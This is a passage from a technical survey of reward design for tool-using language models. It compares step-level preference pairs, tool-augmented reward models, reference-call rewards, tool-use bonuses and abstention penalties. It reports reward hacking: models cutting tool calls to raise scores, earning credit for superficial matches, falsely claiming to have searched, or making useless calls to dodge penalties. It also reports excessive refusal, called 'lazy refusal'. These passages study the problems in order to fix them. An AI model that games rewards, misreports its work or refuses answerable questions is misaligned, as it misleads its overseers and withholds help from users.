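A pair can also compare parts of attempts. In *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used ToolBench's records of ChatGPT solving tasks by depth-first search. ChatGPT tries one sequence of calls and, if it seems hopeless, returns to an earlier point and tries another. This produces a tree with one successful path and several failed branches. Earlier training on this data used only the successful paths.

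At each fork along the successful path, the step that leads to success becomes the preferred response, and the first step of a failed branch becomes the rejected one. In one example, a user wants the details, reviews and offers for an Amazon product, and the model has already fetched the details and reviews. The preferred step fetches the offers, while the rejected step fetches the details again.

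Chen and colleagues built 69,393 such pairs and, after supervised fine-tuning, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on 8,202 of them with DPO. They argue that comparing single steps generalises better than comparing whole paths, because comparing whole paths might teach the model only to recognise good final responses. The labels are still indirect, because a sensible step counts as rejected if later mistakes on its branch made the attempt fail.

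TP-LLaMA completed 65% of the test tasks, compared with 53% for the model that had only fine-tuning. A task counted as completed if the model finished by submitting a final answer that didn't contain words such as "sorry". TP-LLaMA also needed fewer steps on average, 22.6 instead of 32.1.

In an additional, stricter test, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether the answers resolved the requests. The completion rate rose from 29% to 36% when one version of GPT-3.5 judged the answers, and from 50% to 53% when another did. These figures are not fully comparable with the earlier ones, because tight limits on access to the web services reduced the number of usable tasks. The researchers also observe that TP-LLaMA tends to attempt a partial answer where other models abandon the task. For example, when three video-search functions were out of service, it switched to a working one and returned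 the only link it could get, which counts as a full success under the first measure.

A partial answer can be useful if the model says what is missing. Training on these pairs doesn't particularly encourage that, because they rank whatever leads to a final answer higher. Relign's pairs rank stopping above making something up.

### Checking what happened after each choice

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, used software environments that they could return to an earlier state. This allowed them to try alternative decisions from exactly the same point:

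1. The model carries out a task, such as updating a reminder from a note, and the software saves the state before each decision.
2. At up to ten of these points, the researchers restore the state and sample two alternatives to the original decision.
3. The model completes the task from each alternative, always choosing its most probable next token.
4. A program checks whether the result meets every requirement of the task.
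5. If one decision led to success and another to failure, the two become a pair. The researchers keep at most one pair per point.

The method yielded 1,150 pairs. DPO trained the model only on the two differing decisions, which averaged about 70 tokens each. Because the program checks the state of the environment, a model can't win a comparison by falsely claiming to have updated a reminder. But with only one continuation per alternative, the preference may still reflect an accident of wording rather than a better decision.

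Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,395 verified demonstrations and then applied DPO. They tested it on customer-service tasks (τ²-bench), conversations that require several function calls (BFCL) and tasks across a range of services (MCP-Atlas):

| Test | Original model | After demonstrations | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 52.4 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
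| BFCL, multi-turn | 30.4 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| MCP-Atlas | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

As with Relign, most of the improvement came from demonstrations. The gain from DPO on MCP-Atlas was about three of 89 tasks. The gain was clearer on BFCL tasks in which the user leaves out necessary information, where the score rose from 47.0 to 55.0. On tasks where a necessary function was missing, the score fell from 63.0 to 61.5. The pairs seem to have helped the model notice missing arguments but not missing functions.

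### A reward model with its own tools

For open-ended questions, there may be no reference answer or database to check, and a reward model has to judge the text. An ordinary reward model does this from its weights, so it is prone to the same errors in arithmetic and recent facts as the model it scores. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, gave a reward model its own tools. Their system, Themis, receives a question and an answer and works through five stages:

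- Thought: it considers whether it needs a tool.
- Action: it writes a call, for example to a calculator, a code interpreter or a search engine.
- Observation: it receives the result.
- Rationale: it writes out how the evidence bears on the answer.
- Reward: a final layer turns all of this into a number.

The first three stages can repeat. Training combines the pairwise loss of an ordinary reward model with next-token loss on the written stages. Because real examples with a verified tool process were scarce, GPT-4 wrote most of the reasoning and many of the wrong answers in the 13,604 training examples. People ran the tools.

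Li and colleagues then measured how often each reward model gave the better of two answers the higher score. Both models in this table started from the same 7-billion-parameter language model and trained on data for all the tools together:

| Tool needed | Without tools | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 33.67% | 90.91% |
| Multiple tools | 81.25% | 99.31% |
| Calendar | 83.96% | 100% |
| Weather | 83.54% | 100% |
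| Code interpreter | 88.36% | 99.47% |
| Calculator | 94.16% | 98.05% |
| Wikipedia | 92.61% | 93.31% |
| Google search | 72.39% | 64.92% |
| All examples | 75.63% | 93.31% |

Much of the average gain comes from translation, where the ordinary reward model scored the wrong answer higher about two times in three. For factual lookup, the gain with Wikipedia was under one point, and Google search made the ranking worse. Li and colleagues attribute that decline to the variety of sources in the search data. When they trained a separate model for Google search alone, access to search raised accuracy from 65.13% to 76.12%. A search tool can therefore help a reward model, but the benefit was less dependable than for tools that return a single exact result.

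Themis is an exception to the practice of leaving tool output out of the loss, because it did better when training included predicting that output. Without this prediction training, its overall accuracy fell from 93.31% to 90.90%, and its accuracy on examples that needed multiple tools fell from 99.31% to 73.51%.

Better rankings are useful for training only if they lead to a better language model. Li and colleagues report that, on average across four tasks, human evaluators preferred models trained with Themis as the reward in 32% of comparisons against models trained with ordinary reward models. They present this as an advantage, but that depends on how many of the other 68% were losses rather than ties.

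In this design, the reward model uses the tools. It scores an answer based on the question, the answer and the results of its own tool calls, so it can detect a wrong answer but not whether the trained model looked anything up.

### Scoring each call

In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to score each tool call in a trajectory rather than the answer. To produce the training data, the language model DeepSeek-R1 reviewed complete search trajectories and labelled each call yes or no on two criteria, whether it made substantial progress towards the answer and whether its arguments were reasonable. A call counts as good only if both labels are yes. These labels are absolute, so the reward model does not learn from comparisons.

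The motivating example is a question about a man's paternal grandfather. The model sensibly starts by searching for the man's father and finds him, but then gives the father's name as the final answer. An outcome reward penalises the search along with the mistake, whereas scoring each call separately can give the search credit.

When Ma and colleagues put these scores into GRPO in the standard way, the model learned to make fewer calls instead of better ones, a case of reward hacking. They then changed the calculation to compare first calls only with first calls, second calls with second calls, and final answers with final answers. A call's total advantage is then roughly the final answer's advantage plus 0.01 times the sum of the advantages of that call and any later ones.

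With so small a weight, the update still makes a good search less likely when the attempt fails. If three of eight attempts are right, each wrong one has an advantage of −0.77. If one wrong attempt contains the only good first search in the group, that search has an advantage of +2.65 among first calls, but this adds only 0.03 after weighting, for a total of about −0.75. The scores for calls matter more when all eight answers are wrong or all are right, because they alone then determine the update.

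The gains were modest, which fits this arithmetic. Ma and colleagues compared their method with training on the final answer alone, using seven sets of questions. For a 7-billion-parameter model, their method raised average accuracy from 46.90% to 48.62% with GRPO and from 37.94% to 39.95% with proximal policy optimization. A 3-billion-parameter model improved by 1.2 and 2.2 points. Accuracy fell very slightly on one question set in each of the two 7-billion-parameter comparisons.

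### What a judge can reward from the final answer alone

None of these experiments directly compares a judge who sees only the final answer with one who also sees the calls. The notation of the previous section gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose the judge accepts every correct answer but detects a wrong one only with probability d. An accepted answer earns 1, a detected error earns −L, and a call costs c. The average rewards are:

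- memory: 1 − (1 + L)d(1 − p)
- tool: 1 − (1 + L)d(1 − q) − c

Calling therefore earns more than answering from memory when

q − p > c / ( d(1 + L) )

A judge who detects every error has d = 1, which gives the earlier threshold. With L = 0 and c = 0.05, a call is then worthwhile if it raises accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. If the judge detects only one error in five, the gain has to exceed 25 points. A judge who detects no errors gives the model no reason to look anything up. Giving the judge tools, as Themis does, can raise d.

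The judge may also rate an answer higher because it looks well researched. The model can get this higher rating without calling a tool by falsely claiming that it did. Training then encourages the false claim and gives the model no added reason to call the tool. References partly fix this if the software accepts only passages from pages that the model actually opened, as WebGPT's browser did. The model then has to look something up to get the higher rating, but it can do so just as well with a page that is persuasive but unreliable.

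Relign's evaluation suggests how much a judge can miss by checking only whether a task appears complete. The baseline Llama model completed 82.6% of the tasks by the ordinary pass rate, but only 65.3% once Xu and colleagues accounted for hallucinated calls. So about 17% of the tasks had counted as successes although their results depended on a call the model should not have made. After Relign training, the difference was still 10.5 points.

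## Experiments that reward correct tool calls and correct results

A programmed check can reward different parts of a trajectory. The coarsest design compares only the final answer with a known one. A finer design compares each tool call with a reference call, including each argument. Either design can also include a bonus for using the tool. Under GRPO, this bonus has the same effect as an equal penalty for not using it.

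Search-R1, built by Jin and colleagues, uses the coarsest design, rewarding only an exactly correct answer. Its model has one tool, a search engine, and each call takes one argument, the query. Nobody labels good queries or the questions that need a search, so the model has to learn when to search and what to search for from which of its attempts ended in the right answer.

### Comparing each call with a reference

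In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing a model's answer with the correct one gives too little feedback for general tool use, where a task can require several tools with several arguments each. They trained models on 4,000 examples from three existing collections of tool-use data, which include the correct calls for each step. In one collection, random strings replace the names of tools and arguments, so the model has to read the descriptions. They split longer conversations into single steps and put the earlier turns in the prompt. They trained with GRPO, using four attempts per step and no KL penalty.

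The reward has two parts. The format reward is 1 if the output contains the same kinds of parts as the reference (reasoning, a tool call, a reply to the user) in the same order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward adds up three scores:

- Tool names: the number of names that appear in both the model's calls and the reference calls, divided by the number that appear in either.
- Argument names: the same ratio for the arguments of each reference call, summed over the calls.
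- Argument values: one point for each value that equals the reference value.

If S is the sum and S_max the highest possible sum, the correctness reward is

6 × S / S_max − 3

S_max is 1 plus the number of reference calls plus the total number of their arguments. When there are several calls, a program pairs the model's calls with the reference calls in the way that gives the highest score.

Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Lyon on Friday, and the reference is one call to a forecast tool with the arguments city = Lyon and day = Friday. S_max is then 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. A model that passes Saturday as the day gets 1 for the tool name, 1 for the argument names and 1 for the city. Its correctness reward is 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5, and the format point brings the total to 2.5, compared with 4 for a perfect call. The printed formula gives these totals for other responses:

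| Response | S | Correctness | Total with format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact call | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| One wrong value | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both values wrong | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Right arguments, wrong tool | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Exact call plus a call to an unrelated tool | 3.5 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Exact call plus a second forecast for another city | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Answer from memory, no call | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The extra forecast call doesn't lower the reward, because the formula compares sets of tool names and ignores calls left over after the pairing. When the reference contains no call, a model that makes one gets a correctness reward of −3. If neither the reference nor the model's output contains a call, the ratio of tool names is 0/0, so the software needs a separate rule.

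An answer from memory gets the lowest possible reward whenever the reference contains a tool call, even if the answer is correct. This strongly encourages tool use, but the reference is the same whether or not the model knows the answer. The model therefore learns to call tools where the dataset's creators did, which may not be where it lacks the knowledge to answer.

Qian and colleagues tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL), a large test of tool calling. Training with these rewards raised the overall score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from 42.0% to 58.4%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same 4,000 examples lowered it to 36.5%. The rewards also raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from 22.1% to 44.1%, but fine-tuning raised it about as much, to 44.2%.

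They also gave the models a web search tool and multi-step factual questions from the Bamboogle dataset, and graded only the final answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 44.0%, and its calls per question rose from 0.61 to 1.19. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 52.0% to 60.0% with fewer calls, and the 7-billion-parameter model from 69.6% to 72.0%. Training on reference calls therefore also improved the models' answers, although the reward had never depended on whether an answer was correct. The gain was much smaller for the model that was strongest at the start.

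### Credit for a nearly correct call

To find out whether partial credit matters, the researchers replaced it with stricter versions. The table gives overall BFCL scores in per cent:

| What earns credit | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Qwen, 3 billion | Llama, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each matching name and value | 46.2 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| Tool names and argument names only if all match | 40.7 | 52.1 | 39.8 |
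| A call's arguments only if all names and values match | 37.7 | 51.4 | 38.6 |
| The whole set of calls only if everything matches | 36.7 | 51.4 | 36.0 |

Partial credit gave all three models higher average scores, though the difference was less than two points for the larger Qwen model. The effect varied by category and model. Between the most generous reward and the strictest, the small Qwen model's score on a standard set of calls barely changed (78.0% and 76.4%), but its score for making no call when none of the tools fitted the request fell from 56.4% to 12.2%. The Llama model declined unsuitable tools equally often under both rewards, but its score on the standard calls fell from 74.4% to 52.0%.

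Another experiment changed the weight of correctness relative to format. Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, the span of each reward matters more than its maximum. In the original design, correctness spans six points and format spans one. Reducing the correctness range to −1 to 1 made it only twice as wide as the format range, and the scores fell to 39.5%, 51.8% and 42.5%. The small Qwen model again lost most of its ability to decline unsuitable tools. Moving the weight gradually from format to correctness during training gave 45.7%, 53.8% and 46.9%, while an abrupt switch after 30 steps did worse than no switch. Rewarding longer reasoning did make the reasoning longer, but the small Qwen model's score dropped to 33.2%.

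*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, by Zhang, Dong and colleagues, came to the opposite conclusion about partial credit. Their reward is 1 if the format is right and every tool name, argument name and value matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. The arguments can be in any order. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 70,000 examples from two of the three collections that ToolRL used.

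With this all-or-nothing reward, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 84.8% on the single-turn parts of BFCL. The average fell to 83.7% when a correct format alone earned 0.2, and to 82.6% when the right tool name earned another 0.2. On real-world requests, the score fell from 80.4% to 76.6% with both partial rewards. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model earns points for superficial matches without getting the whole call right.

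The two results conflict less than they seem to, because neither team tested the other's best reward. Tool-N1's partial credit covers the format and the tool name, which are the easy parts, but gives no credit for a correct argument. ToolRL's strictest version still gives a separate point for format, so it resembles one of the variants that Zhang and colleagues found inferior.

The size of the models may also matter. If none of four attempts contains an exact call, an all-or-nothing reward gives every attempt 0, and the model learns nothing. Under ToolRL's reward, if one attempt has one wrong value and the others have two, its advantage is +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. A perfect call among three completely wrong ones would produce the same advantages. Partial credit therefore helps a weak model get started, but it can also reinforce a wrong call as strongly as a right one. A stronger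 model produces exact calls more often and needs this help less. Zhang and colleagues did find that their training improved models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters only to a limited extent.

Finally, the tests differ. Tool-N1 prompts the model to make a call at every step, and the reported categories all require at least one call. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a model has become less able to decline to call a tool, which was the main effect of stricter rewards on ToolRL's small Qwen model.

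### Bonuses for using the tool

Experiments with image tools have tested the effect of rewarding tool use itself. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, started with Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter vision model that other researchers had already trained to zoom in on parts of an image. They trained it further on 1,200 questions about the spatial arrangement of objects in photographs, such as which of two things a person is facing. They rewarded only correct answers in some runs, and in others they added the bonus from DeepEyes, an extra reward for a correct answer if the model zoomed in at least once.

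They also tried banning the tool, and adding an entropy term, which pushes the model to spread its probability over more possible continuations and so to try more varied attempts. The starting model scored 54.5% on the test questions. After training, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Attempts that use the tool, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Tool banned | 58.1% | 0% → 0% |
| Correct answers only | 59.2% | about 20% → 2% |
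| Bonus for tool use | 59.9% | about 20% → 100% |
| Correct answers and entropy term | 62.9% | about 20% → 3% |
| Tool banned, with entropy term | 57.8% | 0% → 0% |

With the bonus, the model zoomed in on every question, but its accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with training on answers alone. On a separate test of depth perception, the model with the bonus scored 74.5% and the model that had stopped zooming scored 76.7%, both lower than before training. The gain was also small on medical images with a wider set of tools, where accuracy was 46.3% with the answer reward alone and 47.2% with the bonus.

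Kim and colleagues looked at where the models zoomed in. Halfway through training, the model with the bonus made about three times as many crops per question as the model without it. But the crops for a given question overlapped as much as before, so the extra calls mostly returned parts of the image that the model had already seen. With the entropy term, the crops covered more of the image.

The researchers conclude that tools work as scaffolding, in that using them early in training improves the reasoning of a model that later does without them. The difference between banning the tool and merely letting its use die out is only 1.1 points, which is weak support. The entropy runs support the idea better, because the entropy term raised accuracy only when the model had access to the tool. (The 62.9% is the best score during training on the same questions that serve as the test, so it may be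 somewhat flattering.)

### Separating the tool's contribution from the model's

Accuracy may rise during such training because the model has become better at the questions themselves, not at using the tool. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated the two effects by testing every saved version of a model twice, once with a zoom tool and once without. The change in accuracy with the tool equals the change in accuracy without it plus the change in the gap between the two accuracies.

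They trained two vision models on about 15,000 questions with a reward for correct answers only. Qwen2.5-VL had no earlier training with the zoom tool, while Qwen3-VL had. Averaged over six tests, their accuracy was:

| Model | Without the tool, before → after | With the tool, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4% → 63.4% | 41.9% → 65.4% | −6.4 → +2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.0% → 69.3% | 61.2% → 74.2% | +8.3 → +4.9 |

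Qwen2.5-VL's score rose by 23.4 points with the tool and by 15.0 points without it. The 8.4-point difference arose because having the tool lowered the score at first but raised it slightly by the end. Qwen3-VL's score rose more without the tool than with it, so the advantage of having the tool shrank.

The researchers then split the gap into gains and harms. A gain is a question that the model gets wrong without the tool and right with it, and a harm is the reverse. They counted each separately for questions on which the model called the tool and questions on which it could have but didn't. Training did far more to prevent harms than to produce gains. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on a question it could answer unaided, it got the answer wrong 39.8% of the time before training and 4.4% after. When it called the tool on a question it could not answer unaided, its success rate rose from 9.7%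 to 13.2%. For Qwen3-VL, that success rate fell from 41.1% to 36.6%.

These success rates understate the progress, because the questions a model still fails without the tool become harder as it improves. After training, calls succeeded much more often on the fixed set of questions that the model had failed at the start, but the success rate improved little on questions it still could not answer without the tool.

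Many of the remaining errors were missed tool calls. On three of the tests, the researchers found 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and still got wrong when it could use the tool. The trained model had not called the tool in 271 of them. The researchers examined 100 of these by hand and judged that it should have called the tool in 82. In the 99 cases where it did call the tool, it usually zoomed in on the wrong place (52) or misread a crop that contained the answer (37).

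Ma and colleagues also compared three ways of training: without the tool, with the tool and a reward for correct answers only, and with the tool and an extra 0.1 for correct answers that used it. For both models, training without the tool raised unaided accuracy as much as training with it, to within one percentage point. This is good evidence that most of the improvement came from practising the questions. But training without the tool also made Qwen2.5-VL nearly stop calling it. The bonus made this model call the tool more often, both on questions it could answer unaided and on those it could not, and the gains and harms from tool use both rose. Qwen3-VL, which already knew how to use the tool, behaved much the same under all three.

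Simple arithmetic explains why such a bonus attracts calls to the wrong questions. In the earlier notation, with no cost for calls or wrong answers, a bonus b for a correct answer with the tool makes calling worthwhile when

q > p / (1 + b)

With b = 0.1, a model that is right 90% of the time from memory gets more reward by calling the tool as long as it is right at least 82% of the time with the tool. If it is right 20% of the time from memory, the threshold is 18%. The bonus can therefore outweigh the largest loss of accuracy when the model needs the tool least. With the full extra point in the DeepEyes formula given earlier, calling would increase the reward even if it nearly halved the accuracy, which fits the rise to 100%.

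### A capped bonus that depends on the answer

*LexiHorizon* keeps the search bonus small relative to the reward for a good answer. A language model grades each answer at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the accuracy reward is 0.9 times that grade. Each search call adds 0.5% of this reward, up to 15%, so a wrong answer gets no bonus regardless of the number of searches. The cap also prevents extra searches from making up for a worse answer. An answer graded 0.75 gets 0.675, and thirty or more calls raise this to 0.776, still well below the 0.9 for a fully correct answer without any calls. Each repeated passage that the software detects subtracts 0.05, about as much as eleven calls add to the reward for a fully correct answer.

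When all sixteen attempts at a question are fully correct, the bonus can still determine the update, because the training algorithm, like GRPO, divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. This could encourage needless tool calls on easy questions. Some other researchers therefore base the bonus on how much the model needs the tool.

Training raised the 9-billion-parameter model's scores on three tests of difficult web searches from 51.1% to 59.8%, 32.0% to 35.9%, and 36.4% to 38.5%. None of the experiments removed the bonus, so its share of these gains is unknown. Two results suggest that it was not the main cause. The system also clears old search results from the context, keeping only the latest five in full. With the same bonus but without this clearing, the trained model scored below its starting point on all three tests. With clearing, the model averaged 54.9 calls per question,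 although the bonus stops growing after thirty.

### Whether a reward for the answer is enough

Search-R1 and both vision models improved with answer matching alone, although Qian and colleagues say that it cannot provide the feedback that tool use requires. The ToolRL experiments do not resolve this disagreement, because none of them rewards a final answer. Even the strictest version compares the model's calls with reference calls.

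Search-R1 and ToolRL train models on very different tasks. Search-R1's model writes a free-text query, and most queries return something that it can use or improve on in the next search. ToolRL's models choose among many tools and fill in structured arguments, where one wrong value can make the call fail. If half of a model's attempts at a search question succeed, a group of four attempts contains both successes and failures 87.5% of the time. If a task requires three exact calls and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, only 2.7% of its attempts succeed, and about 90% of groups of four contain no success. The model learns nothing from those groups if it is rewarded only for the answer, but it still learns from them if it gets partial credit for each call.

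The starting model also matters, because an answer reward can only strengthen calls that the model already makes. Jin and colleagues began with an untuned model, and a prompt was enough to make it search. ToolRL began with instruction-tuned models, but the smallest made a call in only 44% of the BFCL cases that tested whether it would use a suitable tool. Mini-o3 had already learned to zoom, but it lost the habit under the answer reward because it could improve without zooming. A model is less likely to stop searching when the questions are about recent or obscure facts. A search can supply information that is in neither its weights nor its context, whereas a zoom tool enlarges an image that the model has already received.

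Unlike reference calls, the answer reward favours searching only where the model does better with a search than from memory, which is an advantage when the goal is to replace guesses with lookups. Reference calls are better at teaching a model to choose among many tools and fill in their arguments. Bamboogle comes closest to a common test of the two rewards, since it asks factual questions and grades only the answers. ToolRL's training beat supervised fine-tuning on Bamboogle at every model size, but Qian and colleagues did not train a model with a reward for answers alone for comparison.

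## Experiments that penalise wrong answers given from memory

Most of the rewards in the previous section pay for something that the model did well. A developer can also deduct reward when the model guesses and is wrong. There are three ways to do this, and they have different effects:

- An error penalty applies to every wrong answer, with or without a tool call.
- A guess penalty applies only to a wrong answer given without a call.
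- A memory charge applies to every answer given without a call, right or wrong.

An earlier section worked out the thresholds for the error penalty and the memory charge. With a guess penalty w and no other deduction for errors, memory earns p − w(1 − p) and a call earns q − c. Calling therefore earns more when

q − p > c − w(1 − p)

With each deduction set at 0.3 and a tool call lowering the reward by 0.05, the middle columns show how much a call must change accuracy to bring a higher reward than answering from memory. Where the figure is negative, the call brings a higher reward even if it lowers accuracy by almost that much.

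| Rule | Memory right 90% of the time | Memory right 20% of the time | Abstaining beats memory when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | +3.8 points | +3.8 points | 0.23 |
| Guess penalty | +2 points | −19 points | 0.23 |
| Memory charge | −25 points | −25 points | 0.30 |

Only the guess penalty gives the model more reason to call a tool on questions where its memory is weak. But the model can avoid the penalty by making any call, ignoring the result and answering from memory. With these numbers, such a call lowers the reward by 0.05 and avoids an expected penalty of 0.3(1 − p), so it raises the expected reward whenever p is below 0.83.

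GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty for wrong guesses. If every attempt with a tool call is right, the group contains only two reward values, so the size of the penalty has no effect. The penalty matters only when an attempt with a tool call is wrong, because that attempt then earns a higher reward than a wrong guess.

None of the six training methods in this section explicitly sets a guess penalty or a memory charge. ToolRL's reward and the flat bonuses for calling a tool, both described earlier, act much like a memory charge. ToolVision's selective bonus, described below, is the closest to a guess penalty.

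### One penalty for every wrong answer

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple error penalty. A correct answer earns 1, an admission of not knowing earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. This is L = 1 in the earlier notation, so answering earns more on average than abstaining when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

The experiments used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The tests covered CRAG, real search queries (NaturalQuestions) and two sets of questions that require several facts (HotpotQA and MuSiQue). In one setting the models relied on memory, and in the other they also had retrieved documents, but they did not decide whether to search in either.

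For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with a two-level reward, which gives −1 for abstaining as well as for a wrong answer. The table shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over the four sets:

| Model and setting | Before training | Two-level reward | Three-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, memory only | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
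| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen, memory only | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

The two-level reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. The three-level reward cut wrong answers by more than half in every setting, but it lowered correct answers by 6 to 10 points compared with the two-level reward. Both models abstained less when they had documents, which suggests they were responding to the available evidence and had not simply learned to refuse.

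The difference comes from groups in which no attempt is right. The model learns nothing from these groups under the two-level reward, but the three-level reward gives an abstention a higher score than a wrong answer. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost none of the tested methods could answer, the Llama model abstained 84.5% of the time and answered wrongly the other 15.5%.

Training with the penalty sometimes raised accuracy more than abstention. On CRAG questions that ask the model to compare two named things, accuracy rose from 49.5% before training to 68.9%, while abstention rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. By contrast, Qwen abstained on 91.1% of the MuSiQue questions when it had no documents, and its share of correct answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

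Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, answering earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. On CRAG with documents, the Llama model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 percentage points and correct ones by 6.1, which is a poor trade unless errors are much worse than refusals.

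In another variant, they sampled 256 answers to each training question before training. If none was right, they treated the question as beyond the model's knowledge and gave abstaining a reward of 1. This variant did not improve on the plain three-level reward. They attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the limits of the model's knowledge changed during training.

### Penalties that the user sets

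A model trained with a single penalty learns one level of caution, so He and colleagues varied the penalty by stating a confidence target t in each prompt, as described earlier. They trained on 30,000 mathematical and multi-step factual questions. The target was 0 in a tenth of the prompts and a random value up to 0.9 in the rest.

For a target of 0.9, the rewards shrink during training from 1 for a correct answer and −9 for a wrong one to 0.1 and −0.9. Their ratio stays the same, so the threshold for answering does too. Keeping the large penalties throughout made the abstention rate fluctuate sharply, while starting with the small rewards meant the target had little effect on the model's behaviour.

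The trained model responded to small changes in the target. On competition mathematics, the researchers raised the target in steps of 0.01 up to 0.95, beyond the range used in training, and the abstention rate rose steadily. At low targets, the model mostly withheld wrong answers and kept the correct ones.

The 30-billion-parameter model did much worse on obscure facts. When it had to answer every question in SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, it got only 8.3% right. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, about the same shortfall as a model trained only to be correct. It abstained more than that model but still answered many questions it had little chance of getting right.

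These are questions on which a search could help most, but the experiments included no tools. In theory, a target would also encourage searching. Substituting L = t/(1 − t) into the threshold for calling gives

q − p > c(1 − t)

At t = 0.9 and c = 0.05, a search is worthwhile if it raises accuracy by more than half a percentage point. The experiments here do not test whether a model would learn to search more when the user asks for more certainty.

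### Why refusing is easier than searching

A search agent that is penalised for errors can respond by searching more or by refusing to answer. Refusing takes one short sentence, while a successful search may take several good queries, a correct reading of the results and a correct final step. Agents therefore tend to give up too early, which *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls "lazy refusal".

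Training only for correct answers can make a model less likely to admit that it doesn't know. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version that other researchers had trained to search, using a prompt that allowed both to say "I don't know". On 80 questions, the trained version was right more often (51% compared with 41%), but it said "I don't know" only about 4% of the time, compared with 19% for the original model.

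Liu and colleagues then tried to bring refusals back by giving a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", but only if none of the eight attempts at a question was right. Under this rule, refusals can lead to more refusals, because they reduce the number of real attempts. If each real attempt succeeds 30% of the time, eight real attempts all fail about 6% of the time. If the model refuses in 80% of attempts, the chance that none of the eight is right rises to 61%, so refusing earns the reward far more often.

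Their full method, BAPO, switches this reward off while the model is still learning to solve the questions, unless refusals fall below 5%. Once accuracy on held-out questions stops rising, the reward applies, except where the eight attempts give many different answers, which the researchers treat as a sign that the model is still exploring. The results for a 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over four question sets, were:

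| Reward for "I don't know" | Refused | Correct | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| 0.5 every time | 53.1% | 30.6% | 62.4% |
| 0.5 if no attempt is right | 35.2% | 37.8% | 56.0% |
| Full method | 16.8% | 44.8% | 52.8% |

With the full method, the model kept nearly all its correct answers, but it refused some questions that could have been answered. At three model sizes, the same base model trained only for correctness failed on about three quarters of the questions that the BAPO model refused and answered the rest correctly.

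### Setting the refusal reward question by question

Zhang and colleagues adjust the reward to each question in a method called AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning). A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal r, which they set as follows:

1. They run a model trained without abstention on every training question and record its success rate p, with a minimum of 0.05.
2. They raise p to a power γ between 0 and 1, which they call the courage factor. The basic refusal reward is r = 1 − p^γ.
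3. During training, they compare the share of refusals in each batch with the expected share, which is the average of 1 − p^γ over the batch.
4. If the model refuses too often, they lower r towards −1. If it refuses too rarely, they raise r towards 1. They smooth this correction over successive batches so that chance fluctuations do not disturb training.

For a question with a success rate of 30%, an attempt earns an average reward of 0.30. Refusing earns 0.70 with γ = 1 but only 0.21 with γ = 0.2. At γ = 0.2, refusing earns more on average than attempting only when the success rate is below about 25%.

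If the expected refusal rate is 25% and the model refuses 40% of the time, the correction, before smoothing, lowers the reward for refusing this question from 0.21 to −0.03. Even a wrong answer then earns more than a refusal.

This is still an error penalty, but its size varies by question. Subtracting r from all three rewards gives 1 − r for a correct answer, −r for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. If these are rescaled so that a correct answer earns 1, the penalty for a wrong answer is L = r/(1 − r), which is 0.27 when r is 0.21 and 2.3 when r is 0.70.

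The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to search Wikipedia. Some runs started from the ordinary model, and others first fine-tuned it on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. They tested the results on three sets of multi-step questions:

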